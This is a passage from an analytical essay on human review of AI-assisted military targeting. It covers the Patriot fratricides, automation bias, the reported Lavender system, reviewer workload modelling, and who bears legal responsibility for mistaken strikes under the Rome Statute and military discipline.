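*Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) tested a different skill, judging a decision to attack without being swayed by its result. Investigators are allowed to consider only the information available at the time of the decision, but a bad result is hard to ignore.

*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes the experiment. Broude and Levy wrote three hypothetical cases, one inspired by an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. German officers had called in an American jet against two fuel trucks that the Taliban had stolen. Local people had gathered to take the fuel, and the strike killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. In each hypothetical case, some participants read that civilians had died and others read that none had, with everything else the same.

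The participants were Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and students in Israel with and without combat experience. All four groups tended to call the attack unlawful when it had ended badly and lawful when it had ended well. The Australian officers resisted this bias fairly well, and the Israeli students with combat experience resisted it best. Broude and Levy suggest that operational experience may protect people better than legal expertise does. Furze doesn't report how large the groups were or how much they differed, so the ranking is best treated as a lead to check.

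The result matters most for choosing investigators and less for the operator, who has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. If an operator breaks off an attack on a launcher, and it escapes and fires on her own side, the panel that reviews her decision should include someone who has worked under similar conditions.

Levy also points to research suggesting that people take fewer risks when they know others will judge them in hindsight. That caution would usually protect civilians when an operator's munition is circling over a village, but a sailor supervising a ship's gun may feel safest letting it keep firing.

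Combat experience seems to have helped in this experiment but not in the other. The two findings are compatible because experience may help people disregard an irrelevant fact without making them agree on how many civilian deaths a headquarters is worth.

Neither experiment resembled work at a weapon's controls. The participants read short descriptions, with no video to interpret and no software recommending an answer. In the first experiment, the researchers decided in advance whether a less harmful attack was available, which a real commander has to find out. The academics were not military legal advisers, and only 46% of them gave law as a field of expertise. Serving lawyers who work on targeting every day might agree with one another more.

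Even so, the experiments give no reason to expect that replacing an officer with a lawyer would make a brigade's decisions in close cases more consistent. Sending all such cases to one brigade commander would help more, because the same person would weigh them all, though she could be consistently wrong.

### One minute in the Patriot control station

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwait–Iraq border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. A Patriot can fire automatically or on its crew's command, and in this case the crew decided to fire.

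According to the British board of inquiry, the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at them. They checked electronically whether it was friendly and got no reply, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed them to do without asking their battalion.

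The board found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and had not learned to spot false alarms. The system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

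In the second shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A false track had looked like an approaching ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the battalion ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

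In the first case, junior people had the authority to fire and did so on the basis of a wrong classification. In the second, a higher headquarters was directing the battery, but its order had a consequence it apparently didn't intend. Higher rank would not have solved either problem. A colonel in the control station would have seen the same symbol for the same minute. The mistake was not a legal one either, since crews may lawfully destroy a missile that is attacking them.

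Training crews on the system's mistakes might have helped. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, argued that its crews learned routine drills but did not develop the expertise to tell when the system was wrong. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. With over 4,000 friendly flights for every such missile, even a system that rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile could produce more false alarms than real ones, so a crew who knew this would have had a reason to hesitate.

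### Who trusts the machine too much

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could change their answers after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI system.

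People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also made a difference, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so something else about the better-informed participants could explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. But the result is a reason to be wary of very short courses, because an operator who has spent an afternoon learning what the software can do may trust it more than one who has never seen it. Operators also need practice with cases in which the software fails, such as when a tracking marker jumps to the wrong truck.

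Rank and legal training are poor substitutes for that practice. A lawyer who knows Article 57 thoroughly may still know little about AI.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known report of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man.

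The officers also said that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each name would check 180 names in an hour, about 18 of them mistakes. Checking that the target was male could catch only the cases in which the software had marked a woman, so it would miss a man marked by mistake because he had the same name as a militant.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

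The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer and doesn't establish how long other reviewers took. In both accounts, a person was involved before each strike, so both describe a human in the loop. They differ on whether that person did enough to make a difference. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examined the reported Israeli systems and concluded that such software increasingly helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

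### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States has used AI in targeting on a larger scale since it and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from Palantir's Maven software, and 13,000 in the first month. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* gave the Trump administration's figure of 11,000 as of the war's 32nd day, for US strikes alone. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cited a CSIS estimate that, after three weeks, the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

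In Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026), a Bulgarian report, Dorsey compared the pace of US strikes in Iran with that of the campaign against Islamic State. The coalition took about six months to strike its first 2,000 targets in Iraq and Syria, while US forces reportedly struck as many in Iran in four days.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in a month averages one about every three minutes and 20 seconds. These rates of attack don't measure how long each target was reviewed, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them long before the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax.

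Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a day off, each target got about five minutes. By his figures, one person now plans targets more than a thousand times as fast as in 2003. He is probably not comparing the same work, and his company sells the software.

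Lyngaas (2026) reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That may be true, but his statement doesn't cover how long those humans have to decide. Lyngaas also reported that a US strike in February hit an Iranian elementary school and killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Members of Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault, and by the end of March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. Until investigators establish how the school became a target, we can't tell from this case whether a longer review would have prevented the strike.

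Faster analysis could in principle protect civilians by leaving people more time to check. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the US introduced AI to its targeting there, although other changes in the campaign could also have contributed.

Whether the saved time goes into checking targets depends on how commanders use the software. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If a brigade uses all the time it saves to find more targets, its reviewers will have no more time to check each one than before.

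### Ninety alerts an hour

A hypothetical brigade uses software that searches drone video for enemy vehicles and sends an alert whenever it finds one. A duty officer must approve or reject each alert. If 90 alerts arrive in an hour, he has 40 seconds for each.

Suppose a proper check takes two minutes. He has to look at the vehicle from a second angle, search the surroundings for people, compare the location with the list of protected sites and confirm that the target is within his authority. The number of reviewers the brigade needs is

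reviewers = alerts per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60.

Properly checking 90 alerts an hour, at two minutes each, takes three duty officers. One officer alone can check only 30, so he must leave the other 60 waiting, reject them unseen, or give every alert a third of the time it needs.

Three reviewers are enough only if they never rest and the alerts arrive evenly. If each reviewer takes 15 minutes away from the screen every hour, the brigade needs four. Alerts also come in bunches. When a column of ten trucks sets off ten alerts at once, three reviewers need eight minutes to review them all, and by then the last truck may be several kilometres away.

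A standard queueing formula gives a rough estimate of the spare capacity needed, assuming that alerts arrive at random and checks vary in length around the two-minute average. With three reviewers, the queue tends to keep growing. With four constantly at their screens, about half the alerts have to wait, and the average delay across all alerts is about a minute. A fifth reviewer reduces that average to about 14 seconds.

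Suppose the brigade replaces the duty officer with a lawyer, who still has 40 seconds for each alert. If she answers the legal questions faster and saves 20 seconds on each proper check, the brigade would need two and a half reviewers instead of three, which in practice still means three. A colonel would also have only 40 seconds for each alert. The proposal to take the lawyer out of the sequence would not add time either, since a duty officer working alone is already short of it.

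| Change | Alerts per hour | Time per check | Fewest reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 2 minutes | 3 |
| A lawyer or colonel reviews instead | 90 | 2 minutes | 3 |
| A lawyer works 20 seconds faster | 90 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 3 |
| Narrower limits on the search | 24 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Narrower limits and a simpler check | 24 | 1 minute | 1, with over half the hour free |

The brigade commander could narrow the search to vehicles of military design on roads outside the villages. If that cut the alerts to 24 an hour, one reviewer could check them in 48 minutes and rest for the other 12. The checks might also become shorter, because there would be fewer houses to search for people. But the software would ignore a rocket launcher disguised as a farm truck or parked in a village. Crews could still look for those with their own cameras, at a manageable pace.

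The brigade could also reduce the workload by having the software send only the alerts it rates as most certain. But certainty about what a vehicle is doesn't mean that nobody is standing next to it. The reviewer would still receive an alert for an easily recognised launcher in a crowded market, whereas a geographic limit would exclude it.

Sorting alerts by urgency would also help. *Fighting at Machine Speed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the artillery officer Megan Ezekannagha, discusses counterfire, in which an army shoots back at enemy guns before they move. It argues that the law allows good-faith decisions on incomplete information when a gun is firing, but that a higher standard applies when there is time to check more. A reviewer should therefore review a gun that is shelling friendly troops first and spend the full two minutes on an empty truck outside a depot, even if that means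 letting the truck drive off.

Ezekannagha also wants operators to be able to edit or override the firing commands that software proposes. Otherwise, she argues, the software effectively makes the legal judgement even if a person formally authorises the attack. She would have each unit name the people who maintain the system, check its data on a schedule and specify who may change its no-strike lists and its settings for estimating civilian harm.

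The brigade also needs a rule for alerts that nobody has time to check. If the software goes ahead when nobody answers, a backlog will lead to attacks that no one has considered. For strikes on trucks and buildings, an unanswered alert should count as a refusal, as a missing answer does on the brigade's targeting form. That rule would not suit a ship under missile attack.

After the brigade sets its limits, it should test them with realistic bunches of alerts, including some false ones. If reviewers start approving trucks without looking at them properly once the rate passes 25 an hour, that rate is the most one reviewer can handle. The commander can then add reviewers or have the software search a smaller area.

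## Who answers for an unlawful strike

When an overloaded reviewer approves an attack on the wrong truck, a court may try someone for a war crime, the army may discipline its people, and the state may owe the victims reparation. The choice of human in the loop largely determines who faces discipline. It has less effect on criminal guilt, because most war crimes require intent, and almost none on the state's responsibility.

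### The commander and her subordinates' crimes

Prosecutors can charge a commander who orders an unlawful attack as they would anyone else. They can also use command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to stop. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets these conditions for a military commander:

- The forces that committed the crime were under her effective control.
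- She knew that they were committing it or about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or punish the crime, or to refer it for prosecution.

One condition for command responsibility at the International Criminal Court is that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control her forces properly. The United States and Israel have not joined the court, but customary law includes a similar doctrine.

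Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever the person's title. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the judges looked at whether a commander could issue orders and have them obeyed, discipline or replace people, and send units into combat or withdraw them. Appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018 on other grounds. A brigade commander would normally have effective control, but a legal adviser would not, even with a veto, because she commands nobody.

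The "should have known" standard applies only to military commanders and people acting as commanders. A civilian superior, such as a defence minister, must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Moving approval from a general to a civilian official therefore makes a conviction under Article 28 harder.

Command responsibility works well when a subordinate commits a crime. Suppose an operator deliberately attacks an ambulance, and his brigade commander had left him on shift after reading two credible reports that he had done so before. The commander could be guilty even though she learned of this attack only after it was over.

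Command responsibility works badly when the machine makes the mistake. If software labels a school bus as a troop carrier and everyone honestly believes the label, no subordinate has committed a war crime, so there is no crime for which the commander could be responsible.

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that the doctrine of command responsibility can still apply if the weapon counts as the subordinate. A commander can direct an autonomous weapon, restrict it to an area or withdraw it, much as she can a soldier. They also think it is enough that the weapon carried out the prohibited act, even though it has no guilty mind, because a commander can be liable for the acts of a soldier who has an excuse such as mental illness.

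Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make the same choices about every weapon they use. A commander also can't punish a munition or hand it over to prosecutors, which are two of the duties on which command responsibility rests. Soldiers are excused from criminal responsibility only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form criminal intent. Spadaro has the stronger case under the present text, since Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and to submitting crimes for prosecution. Extending command responsibility to weapons would take a new rule.

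Command responsibility still covers a commander whose operators or programmers commit crimes. Miller goes further and thinks a commander could be criminally liable if she keeps using a weapon after an error and does not investigate the error. On Spadaro's reading, prosecutors would still need to identify a crime by a human, most likely the commander's own decision to keep attacking.

Intent would be hard to prove. If the software picks the wrong vehicle in 2% of attacks, a commander who orders a hundred attacks has an 87% chance of at least one mistake. She knows that a mistake is likely at some point, but that isn't the same as intending to attack civilians in any particular strike.

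### What the operator knew

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, Gaeta examines theories that would treat an attack by a highly intelligent weapon as the weapon's own act. The question of whether the weapon itself acted hardly arises with a semi-autonomous munition, because a person selected the target. The main issue in a trial of the operator would be what she knew.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A SIPRI study of responsibility for autonomous weapons (2022) explains that Additional Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully" and also requires that the unlawful attack kill or injure civilians. If a strike hit a truck carrying only civilians and killed some of them, the operator's position would be roughly as follows.

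| What the operator thought | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime under Additional Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|
| She knew, or was virtually certain, that they were civilians | Yes | Yes |
| She saw a real risk that they were and accepted it | Disputed | Yes, on the ICRC's reading of "wilfully" |
| She should have noticed but didn't | No | No |
| She had no way of knowing | No | No |

An operator who believes a false label on her screen has made a mistake of fact, and she is not guilty if the mistake means she lacked the necessary intent or knowledge. The more she relies on the software, the easier it may be to show that she didn't know. SIPRI warns that a user could try to avoid responsibility in this way. A court could treat failing to verify a target as evidence of intent, though it is not a war crime in itself.

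Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a superior's order excuses the operator only if she had a legal duty to obey it, did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. If the duty officer has approved an attack on a truck that looks like a launcher, she can probably rely on that order, but not if she can see children climbing into the truck.

The legal position of an operator who can only abort a strike is less certain. Suppose software targets what it classifies as a truck, and the corporal at the screen recognises it as a school bus but does nothing. Whether such inaction counts as committing a war crime was unsettled long before autonomous weapons. The states that drafted the Rome Statute left out a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on one, although some national laws do punish omissions. If an army gives an operator only a veto, his failure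 to stop an unlawful strike may therefore not clearly be a crime.

### The moral crumple zone

Criminal law protects many operators who make honest mistakes, but they may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an accident on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though in a moral crumple zone the human takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

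One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off cooling-water pumps because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

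In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. She deserved some of the blame because she neglected her task, but the people who disabled the automatic braking also contributed to the death.

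Elish studies how people perceive blame, not legal liability, and she doesn't claim that every automated system produces a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians operating it couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had months to find the software error before the story became widely known.

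A strike on the wrong vehicle is closer to the Uber crash in that the operator is exposed to blame. The recording shows her with her hand on the control, and the public may see it before anyone examines the software. The Patriot crews of 2003 were exposed in a similar way, because they fired based on classifications from a system that others had designed.

A lawyer who signed the approval could take the blame in the same way. A commander who says "legal cleared it" can make it look as if the lawyer chose the target, even if she saw only a slide describing it.

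### When legal advice becomes a crime

A legal adviser does not commit a war crime just by getting the law wrong. Article 25 of the Rome Statute makes someone liable for aiding a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A lawyer who advises in good faith that a bus is a lawful target, because she believes it carries soldiers, has no such purpose. If she knows it carries refugees and writes an opinion to persuade a reluctant duty officer to allow the attack, she may be an accomplice.

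Another part of the article covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. It is enough for the lawyer to know that the group intends to commit the crime, even if she would prefer that it didn't. This could apply to a lawyer who keeps approving attacks for a unit she knows is targeting civilians.

Two US military trials at Nuremberg dealt with staff officers and lawyers, though under older law. In the High Command case of 1948, a tribunal trying senior German officers held that a chief of staff has no command authority and isn't guilty merely because crimes took place in his command. But it also held that a staff officer committed a crime himself if he turned a criminal idea into a military order or made sure the order reached the troops.

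The tribunal convicted Rudolf Lehmann, who headed the legal department of the German armed forces' high command, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. He had helped draft criminal orders, including one that let officers order Soviet civilians shot on suspicion, without trial, and removed the duty to prosecute German soldiers for crimes against civilians.

The defendants in the Justice case of 1947 were judges, prosecutors and justice ministry officials. The tribunal convicted ten for their part in using laws and courts to persecute and kill people, and acquitted four. None was on trial for advising a commander about a particular attack. The case shows that legal work can be criminal, but Lehmann's case is the closer precedent for a military lawyer. Neither case supports convicting a brigade lawyer for an honest mistake about a truck.

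If the lawyer marks the target and starts the dive, she carries out the attack herself. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that she meant to help someone else, only that she had the intent and knowledge required of any operator. Her training could also count against her, because she would find it harder than a corporal to claim that she didn't know an order was unlawful.

The ICC has treated people as joint perpetrators when they shared a criminal plan and could have frustrated it by withholding an essential contribution. A lawyer who must agree to each attack has that power. She would still need to share the plan, so approving a strike in good faith wouldn't make her guilty. But approving one dishonestly could make her a principal, whereas ordinary advice might have made her an accomplice.

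### One mistaken strike under three arrangements

In a hypothetical case, software labels a truck on an empty road as a rocket launcher. The truck is a well-drilling rig, and its folded mast looks like launch rails. Brigade orders require whoever approves an attack to view the vehicle from two angles, but the approver views it from only one. The operator marks the truck, and the munition kills three workers.

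Two weeks earlier, another brigade had warned that the software confuses drilling rigs with launchers. The operations staff received the warning but didn't pass it on to the commander, the crews or the lawyer.

| Who approves | Criminal guilt | Military discipline | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade commander | Unlikely; she believed it was a launcher | Commander for the missed check; staff for the warning | Probably yes |
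| Operator | Unlikely, for the same reason | Operator for the missed check; staff for the warning; perhaps the commander for poor training | Probably yes |
| Commander, if the lawyer agrees | Unlikely for either | Commander for the missed check; lawyer only if viewing the truck was part of her job; staff for the warning | Probably yes |

*Criminal guilt.* The result is the same in every row because nobody meant to attack civilians. But an operator who recognised the rig from its drill pipes and workers in helmets, said nothing and attacked could be guilty under any arrangement. If only the commander recognised it and she ordered the attack anyway, she could be guilty while the operator who trusted her was not. National law may also punish killing through gross carelessness, which would put whoever skipped the second look at greater risk of conviction than under the Rome Statute.

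An army can discipline its members for carelessness without proving that anyone intended a crime. After a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people, US Central Command announced that 16 service members had faced administrative or disciplinary action. It said that the crew and others had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they didn't know they were attacking a hospital. None of them faced criminal charges.

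In the invented strike, the second row carries the greatest risk of creating a moral crumple zone. The operator did skip a check, but the warning might have made her look again. If the investigation stopped with her, the next crew would be just as likely to hit a drilling rig. Miller notes that a senior commander could face discipline for failing to train subordinates on what a weapon can and cannot do.

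In the third row, the commander may say that she relied on the lawyer, and the lawyer may say that she treated the truck as a launcher because the commander called it one. Brigade orders have to state which of them must check whether the truck is a launcher. Otherwise, adding the lawyer makes it harder to discipline anyone fairly.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, whether a commander, a corporal or a lawyer approved the strike. Under the Rome Statute, an individual's conviction does not affect the state's responsibility. But governments disagree about accidents. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland has argued that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by the autonomous weapons they use, including through malfunctions.

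That dispute would matter if the commander had approved an attack on a real launcher after completing every check, and a jammed fin had sent the munition into a house. It matters less for the drilling rig, because the brigade skipped a feasible check. The army also had the warning, though nobody involved in the strike had seen it. A state can therefore be responsible even when each individual knew too little to be guilty.

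### Responsibility without control

Responsibility for a strike should arguably match a person's authority and ability to prevent the harm. Punishing a corporal for an error he couldn't detect is unfair, and also pointless, since it can't make him detect the next one. Holding commanders and designers responsible in proportion to their power also gives them a reason to use it carefully.

The principle is hard to apply. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) criticises how often people use accountability and responsibility as broad notions without making them workable in practice. In the drilling-rig strike, the engineer, the operations staff and the approver each had some power to prevent the deaths. Dividing responsibility among them may leave nobody with enough to satisfy the workers' families, which is a good reason for the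 state to compensate the families without waiting for a conviction.

Criminal punishment should depend closely on personal fault, but removal from command need not. A navy may relieve a captain after a collision that happened while she was asleep, because she accepted responsibility for the whole ship when she accepted the power to run it. Jailing her would require proof of what she did wrong. Similarly, the brigade commander could lose her post over a warning that never reached her, without being guilty of a crime.

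*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as another step in a long history of weapons that distance their users from the people they harm, and argues that the moral structure of responsibility stays the same. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate the accountability gap, and compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of people. The comparison is fair for the drilling rig, since a pilot who honestly mistook it for a launcher would probably not be a war criminal either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to Heller that the gap is a problem of people having little or no control over the weapon's targeting.

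Making someone answer for every unlawful strike would not by itself put the strikes under human control. An army could appoint one colonel to answer for every strike in a month. Investigators would always know whom to blame, but the colonel might never see the targets. The appointment would increase control only if fear of punishment led the colonel to demand better information or fewer attacks, and if the colonel had the authority to get them.

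In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, considers it safest to keep autonomous weapons under an operator's direct control at all times. That would make it easier to identify who carried out an attack. But the operator who hit the drilling rig already had direct control of the munition. She lacked a second view of the truck and the other brigade's warning.

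In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give a reason for human control that doesn't depend on finding someone to blame. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but rarely requires them, so a person can choose to hold fire. They consider that freedom essential to human dignity, even if a machine would follow the law more precisely. Suppose the truck had been a real launcher whose crew were climbing out to sleep beside the road. An operator might have asked whether the brigade could capture them. If nobody had the chance to ask, the attack would have been lawful and no one would be to blame, but it would still have lacked that human choice.
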